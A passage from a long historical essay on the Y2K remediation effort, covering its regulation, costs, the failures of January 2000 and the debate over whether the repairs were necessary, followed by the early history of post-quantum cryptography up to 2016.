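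Auditors had more influence over directors. Thomas reports that by 1997 most audit firms had asked their clients in writing for proof that essential systems would work through 2000. Without that proof, the auditors might be unable to approve the accounts on the assumption that the company would stay in business. Companies then demanded assurances from their suppliers, who had to check their own products.

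The letters also led to waste. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, which forced customers to buy new models. Thomas still considers audit one of the main reasons that boards took Y2K seriously. As a former Y2K consultant he may overstate its value, but his criticism of the suppliers suggests that he wasn't simply defending the Y2K business.

Visa, the payment network, used its contracts with banks to push for repairs. It first asked banks to stop issuing cards that expired in 2000, because about 10% of card terminals could not handle them. A year after its original repair deadline, it announced monthly charges for banks whose systems still failed.

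The threat of lawsuits gave companies a reason to repair their products but also discouraged them from saying anything about the results. A company that told others a device was safe might be liable if the device later failed. Competitors also worried that sharing information might break antitrust law.

This silence was harmful, because a fault that one company found was often present in other companies' equipment. On 31 December 1996, the last day of a leap year, software at an aluminium plant calculated a day number of zero and shut everything down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software. Because the two plants could talk freely, the Tasmanian staff heard about the failure in time to switch to manual control, which saved millions of dollars.

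In October 1998 Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act to make it easier for companies to share Y2K information. The act limited the liability of companies that did so in good faith and reduced their antitrust risk. Large telephone companies then offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and electricity companies held regional conferences about faulty chips and how to test them. The main evidence that the act led to these efforts comes from Koskinen's council and an industry association, both of which had supported more sharing. The act also came late, with fewer than fifteen months left before 2000.

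The Y2K Act of July 1999 set procedures and limits for lawsuits over Y2K failures, to discourage frivolous claims and encourage the parties to fix problems before going to court. It can't have done much to start repairs, because by then most large organisations had either nearly finished or were too late for anything except emergency measures.

OMB required agencies to finish by March 1999 because 2000 was approaching, whereas company directors had to act because an auditor might refuse to sign the accounts or an investor might sue. Knowing the date had persuaded few senior managers to act, but auditors and regulators gave them a problem that they would face in the next year's accounts.

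Auditors could ask whether a company would survive 2000 because everyone agreed when the threat would arrive. Aidan Davison and John Phillimore, two Australian researchers whose paper Slate summarises, argue that a single event with a known end was easier for governments to deal with than a long-running problem such as climate change. They add that the computer industry constantly replaced its products anyway, so Y2K mostly meant replacing them sooner.

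### Taskforce 2000 and Action 2000

Britain relied more on publicity. In June 1996 the deputy prime minister wrote to every government department to ask about its systems. The next month the trade ministry, the main employers' federation and a software industry group sponsored Taskforce 2000 to warn private companies about the fault.

The Labour government elected in 1997 wanted a body with more money and full state support, so it created Action 2000. Taskforce 2000 carried on alongside it. Action 2000 started with £1 million, which the government later raised to £17 million. The 1998 budget set aside another £70 million to help small and medium-sized businesses train people to find and fix the fault.

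British companies also needed to agree on what a repaired system was. In January 1997 the national standards body, BSI, published four rules: the current date must never interrupt a system, calculations must work the same way before and after 2000, the century must be clear in all stored and exchanged dates, and 2000 must count as a leap year. Windowing satisfied the third rule as long as the method was unambiguous. Buyers wrote the rules into contracts, which let them hold suppliers to promises that products were "compliant". The US government adopted a single definition for its own purchases at about the same time.

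International coordination came much later, when the United Nations held its first meeting of national Y2K coordinators in December 1998. About 120 countries sent delegates, "probably half of whom weren't sure why they were there", as Koskinen later remarked. When the coordinators met again in June 1999, more than 170 countries took part, and nearly all had begun a serious national effort.

### What the repairs cost

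The best-documented cost figure covers only the US government. The Office of Management and Budget added up the agencies' own reports and reached a final total of $8.34 billion, three times the May 1997 estimate. The Department of Defense accounted for $1.05 billion of the $1.3 billion increase in early 1999. The total includes finding faults, repairs, testing, contingency plans and equipment such as air conditioning. It excludes replacements that agencies would have bought anyway and the federal share of the cost of work on state computers.

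Estimates of total US spending vary by more than a factor of two. The Department of Commerce put spending by government and business at about $100 billion. International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research company, estimated $134 billion, and the consultancy Gartner estimated $150 billion to $225 billion. IDC estimated worldwide spending at $320 billion, while a *Newsweek* journalist put it at $500 billion. Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence for it is poor.

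The Senate committee found no agreed method behind these figures. Many organisations multiplied their lines of code by a standard price, often a dollar a line. This would greatly overstate the cost of work done after automatic tools had cut the price to a few cents a line.

Replacements are even harder to count. A company that bought a new accounting system in 1998 might have needed one by 2001 anyway, so perhaps only the cost of buying it early should count as Y2K spending. The Department of Commerce acknowledged that some of the spending only brought such investments forward.

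Spending also varied widely between countries. IDC estimated that in 1999 alone the United States spent $34 billion, Italy $2.5 billion and Venezuela $100 million. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the United Nations had set up that February, used telephone lines as a rough guide to how many digital systems each country had. It calculated that spending was about $195 a line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. The centre said the gap arose because American systems were more closely connected, and so harder to repair, and because countries that started late could use tools that the early starters had already paid to develop.

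## January 2000 and the dispute over whether the repairs were needed

Power stations, banks and airlines worked almost normally in the first days of January 2000. Organisations reported hundreds of computer faults, but the Senate's Y2K committee concluded in its final report that none had caused serious disruption. Many people who had worked on the repairs took this as proof that they had succeeded, while others thought there had never been much to repair.

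Nobody can rerun January 2000 without the repairs, so both sides argue from indirect evidence, mainly the faults that testing uncovered and the experience of countries and businesses that had done little to prepare.

### What failed

Britain's most public failure came in the last week of December 1999, when card terminals made by Racal and supplied by the bank HSBC began rejecting valid cards. According to a news report that Thomas quotes, the terminals looked four working days ahead when they processed a payment, so they were already handling dates in 2000. Retailers claimed they lost $5 million in sales.

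The most significant failure in the United States on 1 January seemed to involve a reconnaissance satellite, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1st Day of Y2K Rollover Proves to Be Like Any Other Old* (2000). The fault was in a ground station. The Pentagon could not process any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and for several days afterwards it received only a small amount of data from five satellites.

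The table gives some of the other failures that Thomas and the Senate committee list. The committee took its examples from news services and other sources it considered reliable, but it could not check each one or be sure that Y2K caused it.

| System | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wind-shear warnings at several US airports | Failed at the rollover; all working again in just over two hours |
| Boiler pump in the Russian Far East | 8,900 people lost their heating |
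| Medicare payments, United States | $50 million arrived a day late |
| Police dispatch, Navajo Nation | Seven of eight servers failed; staff worked by hand until 19 January |
| Central court in Bari, Italy | The system erased its data for 1999 |
| Hospital dialysis, Egypt | Three machines stopped; staff soon fixed them |
| Provincial court, South Korea | 170 people received summonses for 4 January 1900 |
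| Video rental shop, New York State | A customer received a bill for $91,250 |

The two accounts differ on nuclear power. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, citing a news story that is no longer online. The committee lists minor faults at seven American plants, none in safety systems, and a failure in Ukraine that cut power generation by 45%, but no shutdowns. The committee's version is more believable, because 15 reactor shutdowns would have been hard to miss.

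The worst known harm to patients came from PathLAN, a laboratory system in nine British hospitals, which began calculating women's dates of birth incorrectly in January 2000. The chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, so the error distorted the results of prenatal screening. More than 150 women received wrong results, and hospitals told some who were at high risk that they needed no further tests. According to Thomas, who cites a *Guardian* article from September 2001, the fault came to light only much later, when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

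Some of the damage came from the repairs. Thomas attributes the satellite failure to a faulty Y2K fix. In Manatee County, Florida, Y2K fixes produced incorrect utility bills, and 20,000 customers got the right ones a month late. An Australian utility company could no longer collect direct debits or issue accurate bills after a badly handled replacement of its systems. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

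Windowing, the repair that kept two-digit years and assigned each to a century, postponed other failures. The committee warned that software repaired this way might fail as it approached its cut-off year, which was 2020 for some systems. Thomas wrote in 2017 that nobody knew how many of these systems were still running.

### The case for fixing on failure

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) makes the fullest argument that the repairs were excessive. John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, had already criticised the preparations in newspaper articles in 1999. He accepted that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems, and that a few critical systems deserved a vigorous effort. For everything else he favoured "fix on failure", repairing systems only if they broke.

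His main evidence was the countries that had done little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italy repaired only critical systems. That November, Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The US and Australian governments planned to evacuate non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. But midnight passed in Europe without serious trouble. Small businesses and schools that had not prepared also reopened in January with few problems.

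Quiggin thought governments could have foreseen this by mid-1999. Many organisations had already started their 2000 financial year, some of them badly prepared, and he knew of no critical system that had failed. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would happen in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since he knew of no critical failures so far, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

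This reasoning works well for payroll and accounting software, which handles future dates, but not for a factory controller that reads only the current date and so can't have a Y2K failure before the rollover. Gartner itself forecast a spike in embedded-system failures at the rollover.

Quiggin argued separately that any machine that depended on the right date would already have failed, because changing a controller's battery resets its date. That is a good reason to expect few such machines, but there were some, including those at the aluminium plant that shut down on the last day of 1996 and the Swedish reactor that stopped during a test.

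Quiggin thought organisations overspent mainly because of how managers expected others to judge them. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for saving money but would take the blame for any failure, while repairing everything was safe because a quiet January would look like the result of the repairs. The threat of lawsuits strengthened this incentive, and Quiggin believed it helped to explain why only English-speaking countries had panicked. He thought lobbying by consultants mattered less, because it had only amplified an existing concern.

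Spending figures don't fit that last claim very well. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) compared 50 countries and found that Sweden spent the most per telephone line, $318, compared with $195 in the United States. According to the Senate committee, some analysts thought that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. Fear of lawsuits may have raised American spending, but it doesn't explain why Sweden spent more per line.

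Some officials did have doubts. Australia's Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, The Canberra Times later reported in *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

### What Cambridge University found

Few organisations published what their repair teams had found. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), which appeared three weeks before the rollover, was an exception. It surveyed Cambridge University, where Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, sat on the Y2K committee. Cambridge was a useful sample because its more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges included medical departments that treated patients, laboratories with dangerous equipment, and colleges that ran much like hotels.

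In July 1998 Anderson had told the departments that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption and only a 20% chance that Y2K would do no measurable damage to the economy. He changed his mind after seeing the returns, which showed that most systems were fine. Most of the faulty ones only needed their dates reset in January, and others would print a wrong date that did not matter to their users. The university replaced some equipment that it couldn't repair, including two building access systems and three intruder alarms, but staff could have replaced a failed electronic lock with an ordinary one in half an hour.

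Anderson concluded that none of the faults would have seriously affected the university if everyone had ignored them until January. He wrote that most of the effort had been wasted and that a small business owner who did nothing was probably acting rationally.

His survey also shows how an organisation could benefit from repairs that it hadn't made. The manufacturers of all the major equipment with a fault, such as the university's NMR scanners, supplied software patches in time. Anderson assumed that they would otherwise have faced lawsuits. The university mostly wrote letters asking suppliers for reassurance, and the suppliers' lawyers made sure that the replies contained no commitments.

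He also thought that large banks could not safely wait. In 1986 he worked for a bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit years. His manager warned that 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before 2000, followed by 90-day deposits and finally current accounts. The bank installed the software anyway and later spent a fortune correcting it. John Koskinen, who led the US government's effort, made a similar point about telecommunications and finance on 1 January. UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) quotes him as saying that without the repairs, "their systems would simply have not functioned."

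### Why the late starters escaped

Thomas begins his reply to the sceptics with faults that testing caught. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have left ships without steering control. BP Exploration told its consultants that one error on its oil platforms justified the whole cost of its programme.

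These reports are hard to check. Thomas heard about BP from consultants who worked for him, and he found the Coast Guard example on a website. In the blog post *Mini Y2K on the way*, Quiggin (2005) dismissed such stories as anecdotes that nobody had reason to believe. This goes too far, because some organisations described their own failed tests in public. Chrysler's chairman, for example, talked about a test that left nobody able to get in or out of a plant. But a test that stops a system doesn't show how long the staff would need to restart it. Chrysler could easily have survived an hour of locked gates, but a month would have been very expensive.

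Thomas also argues that late starters benefited from others' work, because by 1999 suppliers had corrected their products and automatic tools had made the remaining repairs quick and cheap. An article in The Conversation makes the same point about the software patches that suppliers released worldwide. The Senate committee added that multinational companies had repaired their foreign sites and pushed the countries around them to prepare. It also thought outsiders had underestimated the work done in the last two months of 1999. Some organisations that had started too late to do anything else put extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation.

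Quiggin found this argument inconsistent with the campaigners' claim that every organisation must check vast numbers of individual devices, since organisations would then benefit little from each other's work. If countries could rely on American repairs, he asked, why hadn't Australia done what Italy did?

When a manufacturer corrects a product, every customer who installs the correction benefits. In January, some American shops charged customers twice because they had not installed a free update to their payment software. But a bank that has modified its accounting package thousands of times must repair it itself. Italy could therefore get much of its protection from abroad, though not all of it. Quiggin's question about Australia is harder to answer. Somebody had to do the work first, but a country that imported much of its software could probably have waited longer and spent less.

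He also doubted that countries such as Italy escaped because they depended less on computers. That might be true of very poor countries, he wrote, but Italy had computers everywhere. He added that countries with older mainframes and programs should have suffered more. The closer connections between American systems could explain some of the difference in cost, but not why Italy's old systems caused so little trouble.

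### Failures that nobody reported

According to the Senate committee, the full extent of the failures will probably never be known because companies and governments had no incentive to report them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents on the Cooperation Center's website, although news services had described many. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said some people abroad had later denied real failures out of embarrassment (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). The committee's list suggests that faults affected about 5% of private firms in Britain and more than 15% of small businesses in France.

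The unreported failures were probably small, because a company can hide a payroll error far more easily than a country can hide a blackout. They show that the fault was common, but they also support Quiggin, because they suggest that staff could deal with most failures afterwards. He quotes the final report of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which cited surveys in which over 70% of companies had experienced Y2K faults before the rollover. The public had heard about almost none of them. Quiggin took this as an admission that most small businesses had successfully fixed their systems after they failed.

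But fixing on failure is easier when few others need help. A small firm whose accounts program broke in January 2000 could call on programmers who had spent years practising and had little other work. If most large companies had also waited, they would have wanted the same people in the same week. The approach also depends on somebody noticing the failure, and nobody noticed it for months at the nine hospitals with PathLAN.

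### What the comparison of spending can show

Italy prepared less than the United States did, but it still spent $97 per telephone line in 1999 alone, half the American figure.

The real gap was probably larger, because American organisations had started years earlier. The research company IDC's total of $134 billion for the United States is about $780 a line. If Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, the United States outspent it by about eight to one over the whole effort. The comparison suggests that an industrial country could avoid disaster with a much smaller and later effort if others had already made theirs. It can't show what would have happened if every country had behaved like Italy.

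A better test would compare similar organisations in the same country. Anderson had noticed that his local water company was spending about £30 million on Y2K, while a similar company in the north of England was spending about 1% of that. He found it hard to believe that their systems differed so much. If both companies had equally few breakdowns in 2000, most of the £30 million was probably unnecessary. Ruling out luck would require many such pairs of companies, and records of which patches each company had installed.

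A useful record for each system would list the faults repaired, what the system would have done if each had been left alone, how soon somebody would have noticed, and how much the repair would have cost then. Cambridge's returns contained some of this information. Governments could have asked for the rest, but Quiggin found no proper evaluation in either Australia or the United States. Australia's official account of its effort, which had cost an estimated A$12 billion, was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

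Even with good records, the answer would depend on what people knew when they spent the money. Suppose that checking an embedded chip costs $100. If 2.5% of chips are faulty, as forecasters thought in early 1999, the check is worthwhile whenever a failure would cost more than $4,000 ($100 ÷ 0.025). By the end of the year, analysts expected a rate of 0.001%, so a failure would have to cost more than $10 million to justify the same check. Many checks that seemed sensible in January 1999 would therefore have seemed wasteful by December. But analysts got the lower figure from test results, so it was the early checks that showed most later ones were unnecessary.

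The Senate committee concluded that the spending was justified given what was known beforehand, because testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the risks of doing less were too great. Its judgement carries limited weight, because it had spent almost two years urging people to act. It had also predicted in 1999 that the most serious effects would occur abroad, and it admitted it was somewhat surprised when they did not. The Cooperation Center, which was in direct contact with national coordinators, predicted the outcome more accurately. By its own account, it had been predicting few or no serious disruptions since September 1999.

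Quiggin's advice would have saved less than the totals suggest. He thought the evidence was sufficient early in 1999 and decisive by mid-year, but IDC's figures imply that US organisations had spent about three-quarters of their Y2K money before 1999 began. The case for spending less before then has to rest on earlier, much weaker evidence.

The repairs to large financial and administrative systems were probably necessary, because those systems constantly calculated with dates and their owners could not easily work without them. Much of the checking of embedded chips and small businesses' equipment was probably unnecessary. Nobody has the data to say how much money was spent on each.

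### How Y2K became a joke

Less than 12 hours after the new year reached the US mainland, officials were already answering questions about whether the Y2K predictions had been overblown, according to UPI. On 6 January, Rankin (2000) used his New Zealand column, *Rankin On Thursday*, to reply to people who were calling Y2K a conspiracy by computer consultants, arguing that the benefits had exceeded the costs.

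Most people had heard much more about possible disasters than about repairs. Companies had reasons to keep quiet about their work. One former IT director told Uenuma that executives at his grocery chain avoided publicity because they feared embarrassing headlines if the cash registers failed. A programmer who had spent five years on Y2K received lunch and a pen. The Senate committee and the Cooperation Center could have explained the result, but the committee disbanded on 29 February 2000 and the Center planned to disband the next day.

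The repairs had succeeded, but some people had also exaggerated the danger. Thomas concedes that suppliers and consultants did so to make sales, and others to get organisations to act. When the worst predictions did not come true, people could easily conclude that the whole problem had been invented.

The usual defence of the spending did little to settle the dispute. In *A precautionary tale*, Phillimore and Davison (2002) noted that there had been little discussion of whether the spending was justified, and that the most common answer was that it had been worthwhile "just to be on the safe side". They saw Y2K as an example of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious danger before they have full scientific certainty about it. They were surprised that the companies and governments behind the Y2K effort routinely opposed the same reasoning on environmental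 issues. Quiggin objected that precaution doesn't require reducing a risk to zero.

Twenty-five years after the rollover, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind about whether the repairs were needed and that the public was confused. The confusion extends to experts. In USC Dornsife's *Panic like it's 1999*, the computer scientist Barath Raghavan says that the media turned "a little problem" into a catastrophe, but he also calls Y2K an example of experts raising a problem and people solving it.

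People have used the memory of Y2K in later arguments. The Times Higher Education opinion piece *Time to speak up against the doom merchants* used it to dismiss warnings about the environment. The Conversation reports that climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists often cite it as a reason to distrust experts.

It is much harder to show that the memory of Y2K changed a decision. None of these examples includes a government or company known to have done less about a later threat because of Y2K. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, observed that climate sceptics had mostly gone along with the preparations before 2000 and began citing Y2K as a false alarm only after nothing happened. This suggests they were using it to support a view they already held.

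Thomas suspects that organisations kept building software the same way because the repairs had worked so well that nothing forced them to change. In 2017 he listed some of the weaknesses they still tolerated, including an almost universal reliance on encryption that quantum computers might one day break.

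## Post-quantum cryptography before NIST's call for proposals, 1994 to 2016

When Peter Shor presented his algorithm in 1994, cryptographers already had public-key schemes that it could not break. They had invented these schemes for other reasons, and almost nobody used them. The cryptographer Jacques Stern, who spoke at PQCrypto 2006, the first workshop on post-quantum cryptography, observed that RSA had millions of keys in use while most other public-key schemes existed only in textbooks.

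Early researchers wanted to know which post-quantum schemes were secure and whether they could be made practical. For about ten years, their work attracted little official interest. By the end of 2016, the US government was asking cryptographers around the world to submit replacements for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

### Schemes older than the threat

Robert McEliece published his encryption scheme in 1978, a year after RSA's inventors first described theirs. It uses an error-correcting code, which adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors introduced by a noisy line. In McEliece's scheme, the sender encodes the message with the receiver's public key and then deliberately flips some bits. The receiver knows the code's hidden structure and can correct the errors quickly. The code looks random to anyone else, and nobody knows a fast way to correct many errors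 in a random code, even with a quantum computer.

According to NIST's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Chen, Jordan and colleagues, 2016), nobody had broken the scheme after almost forty years. Its drawback is the size of its keys. A cautious version that European researchers recommended in 2015 turns 5,413 bits of message into 6,960 bits and adds 119 errors. Its public key is a table of bits with 5,413 rows and 1,547 columns, which takes up about one megabyte, roughly 4,000 times the size of a 2,048-bit RSA key. Several researchers tried to shrink the table by using codes with more regular patterns, but attackers exploited some of those patterns.

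Hash-based signatures date from 1979. A hash function turns any input into a short, random-looking number, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from that number to the input. To sign a single bit, the signer first picks two secret random numbers and publishes the hash of each. The signer then reveals the first secret to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed number and comparing the result with the published hash. Longer messages need more pairs.

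The signer can use each set of secrets only once, because a forger who has seen two signatures from the same set can mix the revealed numbers to sign something else. Ralph Merkle solved part of this problem by combining many one-time keys into a tree of hashes with a single public key at the top. But the signer still has to record which keys have been used, and restoring a computer from an old backup would erase that record. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, called this "a huge foot-cannon" for most users (quoted in Lange, 2016, *Standardization of post-quantum cryptography*).

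In 1987 Oded Goldreich proposed a tree so large that a signer could pick keys at random and almost never repeat one. His signatures would have been about 0.6 megabytes each. Tanja Lange and her colleagues later cut this to 0.041 megabytes with a scheme called SPHINCS. Hash functions cannot provide encryption, however, because the receiver of an encrypted message must be able to reverse the scrambling.

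Other families had a worse record. In multivariate schemes, which Tsutomu Matsumoto and Hideki Imai proposed in 1985, the public key is a set of quadratic equations with many unknowns, and a signature is a solution to them. NESSIE, a European project that evaluated cryptography, approved a multivariate signature called SFLASH in 2003, but cryptographers broke it completely four years later. A newer family used isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves, but in 2016 Chen and colleagues thought too few people had studied it to justify much confidence.

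### Learning with errors

The main standards NIST eventually published belong to a different family, lattice-based cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy on squared paper, but no known method does it quickly in hundreds of dimensions when the grid is described in an unhelpful way.

Research on lattices sped up in the 1990s. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that solving random cases of one type of lattice problem is as hard as solving the worst cases of another. Two years later Jeffrey Hoffstein, Jill Pipher and Joseph Silverman published NTRU, a fast encryption scheme with fairly small keys but no proof of this kind. Attackers broke some early versions.

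In 2005 Oded Regev introduced a problem called learning with errors. In a small example, a receiver chooses two secret numbers, x = 12 and y = 37, and publishes three equations about them with slightly wrong answers. All the arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so 356 becomes 56.

- 5x + 8y ≈ 57 (the exact answer is 56)
- 14x + 3y ≈ 78 (the exact answer is 79)
- 9x + 21y ≈ 87 (the exact answer is 85)

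Anyone with the exact answers could find the secrets with school algebra. Multiplying the first equation by 14 and the second by 5, then subtracting, removes x and leaves 97y = 89. The only two-digit number that fits is 37. But the published answers give 97y = 8, so y seems to be 64. Multiplying the equations also multiplied the errors, and two errors of size 1 became an error of 19. With hundreds of unknowns, an attacker would have to repeat this step hundreds of times, and the errors would grow too large for the attacker to recover the secrets.

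The receiver can still use the equations to receive a message. To send one bit, the sender adds some of the equations together, for example the first and third, which gives 14x + 29y ≈ 44. To send a 0, the sender transmits 14, 29 and 44. To send a 1, the sender adds 50 to the last number and transmits 14, 29 and 94.

The receiver knows x and y and computes 14 × 12 + 29 × 37 = 1,241, which becomes 41. The receiver then subtracts 41 from the last number, which leaves 3 if the bit is 0 and 53 if it is 1. The errors shift both results by 3, but the receiver can easily tell a number near 0 from a number near 50.

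An eavesdropper could break this example by trying all 10,000 possible pairs of secrets. Real schemes use hundreds of unknowns, so guessing is hopeless. All the possible lists of exact answers form a grid, called a lattice. The published answers are a point close to the lattice, and finding the secrets means finding the lattice point it came from.

Regev proved that a fast way to solve learning with errors would also give a fast quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of some well-studied lattice problems. Keys chosen at random are therefore not an easy special case. The proof doesn't rule out a fast algorithm for the lattice problems themselves. Regev was looking for one, and at PQCrypto 2006 he gave a lecture on attempts to solve them with a quantum computer. Chen and colleagues also warned that it was difficult to estimate the exact security of a lattice scheme, even against known attacks.

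Regev's original scheme needed large keys. Later versions generate many equations from a few numbers by rearranging those numbers in a fixed pattern, which makes the keys much smaller but adds structure that attackers might exploit. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the three standards that NIST published in 2024, descend from these versions.

### From a workshop to a research field

Daniel J. Bernstein introduced the term "post-quantum cryptography" in 2003, according to Lange. Researchers met in Leuven, Belgium, for PQCrypto 2006, where the opening lecture was about whether quantum computers can be built.

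Nine of the 20 talks at the 2006 workshop dealt with multivariate schemes, compared with four on lattices and one each on codes and hash-based signatures. Much of the work consisted of attacks. Jintai Ding and colleagues presented one on a multivariate scheme that other researchers had proposed at a conference earlier that year. Jean-Charles Faugère and Ludovic Perret had solved a challenge from 2003 in less than a second. None of NIST's first standards came from the multivariate family, so a funder who had backed only the most active line of research in 2006 would have missed the most useful lines.

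According to the Lorentz Center's announcement of a later Dutch workshop, *Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum Algorithms*, a research community started to form around the Leuven meeting. Further PQCrypto meetings took place in Cincinnati in 2008, Darmstadt in 2010, Taipei in 2011 and Limoges in 2013. In 2009 Bernstein, Johannes Buchmann and Erik Dahmen edited a textbook, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, which gave newcomers one place to read about the main families.

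NIST published its own survey of the field the same year, written by Ray Perlner and David Cooper. In 2012, NIST started a project to build a research team and work with other standards bodies (Moody, 2020, *Cryptography in a Post-Quantum World*). The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) held its first workshop on "quantum-safe" cryptography in 2013.

The European Union named post-quantum cryptography as a topic in a 2014 call for research proposals. One of the resulting projects, PQCRYPTO, ran from 2015 to 2018 and set out to design a collection of secure schemes and make them faster on phones and servers. The EU also funded the SAFEcrypto project, and Japan supported related mathematics through its CREST programme.

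In April 2015 NIST held a two-day workshop in Gaithersburg, Maryland. NIST invited universities, companies and government bodies to discuss "potential future standardization", according to its event page, *Workshop on Cybersecurity in a Post-Quantum World* (2017).

The PQCrypto meetings give a rough measure of the field's growth. The 2014 figures come from the University of Waterloo's *PQCrypto 2014* and the conference proceedings, *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Mosca, 2014). The 2016 paper counts come from that year's proceedings, *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Takagi, 2016), and the attendance figure comes from Lange.

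| Meeting | Attendance | Papers or talks |
|---|---|---|
| PQCrypto, Leuven, May 2006 | – | 20 talks |
| PQCrypto, Waterloo, October 2014 | 125 | 16 papers from 37 submissions |
| NIST workshop, Gaithersburg, April 2015 | Over 140 | – |
| PQCrypto, Fukuoka, February 2016 | Over 200 | 16 papers from 42 submissions |

Post-quantum cryptography was still a small field in 2016. Everyone at the Fukuoka meeting could have fitted into one lecture hall, and they hoped to replace schemes that protected most of the internet's traffic.

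### The NSA's announcement

In August 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government secrets, announced that it planned to move to quantum-resistant algorithms. The agency had publicly backed elliptic-curve cryptography for twenty years. Elliptic curves were the only public-key method in Suite B, the list of recommended algorithms it introduced in 2005.

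The first version of the NSA's statement, from 11 August, said only that a move would come "in the not distant future". Eight days later, after many people had asked for clarification, the NSA announced that it would itself begin the move.

The NSA advised suppliers and partners that had not yet adopted Suite B not to spend much on doing so and to prepare instead for quantum-resistant algorithms, although nobody had yet standardised a full set of them. Cryptographers already knew that a quantum computer would break elliptic curves, but the advice surprised them. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) tried to explain it in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, noting that most people expected elliptic curves to remain in wide use for at least another ten or twenty years. They also reported that the NSA had not consulted NIST or warned the large companies that supplied the government, and that even researchers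 in its own defensive branch were surprised. Some of this came from anonymous sources, and they stressed that theirs was not an academic paper.

Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 cast doubt on the simplest explanation, that the NSA knew a quantum computer was close. They showed that the agency's work on quantum computers was part of a $79.7 million programme, a tiny fraction of its budget, and was no more advanced than university research. The NSA could have made a secret breakthrough after the leak, but doing so within two years would have been remarkable.

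Some people suspected that the NSA wanted everyone to adopt new schemes that it could already break. The agency had earlier put a back door in a standard method of generating random numbers, and Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had secretly paid the company RSA $10 million to make that method the default in one of RSA's products.

Koblitz and Menezes doubted that the NSA would try this with a whole family of schemes. The earlier back door depended on a secret number that only the NSA knew, so other attackers could not use it. But anyone clever enough to find a mathematical weakness, including Russian and Chinese cryptographers, could use it to attack American users.

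An NSA official gave a company a more mundane explanation based on agency budgets. Some government agencies with small security budgets had been slow to adopt elliptic curves, and the NSA didn't want them to spend their money on that upgrade and have none left for post-quantum cryptography. Koblitz and Menezes thought this might make sense for agencies but not for companies, whose security budget in one year has little to do with their budget fifteen years later. They suggested that the NSA might have had a political motive. Few people would trust its advice on elliptic curves after the Snowden leaks, so it may have wanted to move on to recommending something else.

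The official explanation fits the agency's history better than they allowed. The NSA had asked everyone to move to elliptic curves in 2005. By 2010 so few had done so that it had to allow RSA again for information up to the Secret level, and in 2015 it was still addressing organisations that had not moved. In its 19 August statement, which Moody quotes, the agency gave "experience in deploying Suite B" as the reason to start planning early. After one change of algorithms had dragged on for ten years, it had good reason to start the next one early, whatever it thought about when a quantum computer would be built. This doesn't explain why it failed to warn NIST, so concern for its reputation may have affected the timing. Koblitz had helped to invent elliptic-curve cryptography, so he was not a neutral judge of a decision to abandon it.

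The announcement helped post-quantum cryptography but also made some people suspicious of it. Lange complained that the NSA "comes late to the party and botches its grand entrance", and that people were now warning others against post-quantum cryptography because the NSA wanted them to use it.

### Why the field grew

NIST's project, ETSI's workshops, the EU's call for proposals and the NIST workshop with over 140 people all came before the NSA's announcement in August 2015, so the announcement cannot have started the growth. It probably widened the audience. Attendance at PQCrypto rose by at least 60% between the 2014 and 2016 meetings, but submissions rose by only 14%. The comparison is rough, because the meetings took place on different continents and researchers had only a few months after the announcement to write papers for the 2016 meeting.

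Advances in quantum hardware gave officials a better reason to pay attention. In the mid-1990s, experimental devices made errors in about 5% of operations, but according to early theory, long calculations required fewer than one error in a million. As the devices improved, better error correction raised the error rate that calculations could tolerate, and by 2015 both rates were around 0.5%, according to Moody. Chen and colleagues described this as a significant milestone that had attracted more investment from governments and companies.

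But these experiments used only a few qubits. Koblitz and Menezes pointed out that the largest number anyone had factored with Shor's algorithm was 21, and that the experiment used a simplified version that required knowing the factors in advance. Anyone who judged progress by the size of the numbers factored would have seen almost none. The important progress was in error rates, which only specialists followed.

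Much of the theory behind post-quantum cryptography came from people who were not mainly worried about quantum computers. Lattices attracted many cryptographers because they made new things possible, such as fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. This work also improved understanding of the lattice problems behind post-quantum schemes. Far fewer researchers would probably have studied lattices if their only use had been defence against a hypothetical machine.

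Public funding then paid for researchers to choose key sizes, write fast software and compare schemes. Chen and colleagues credited the European and Japanese projects with advances toward practical use, though nobody can say how much of that work would have happened without the grants.

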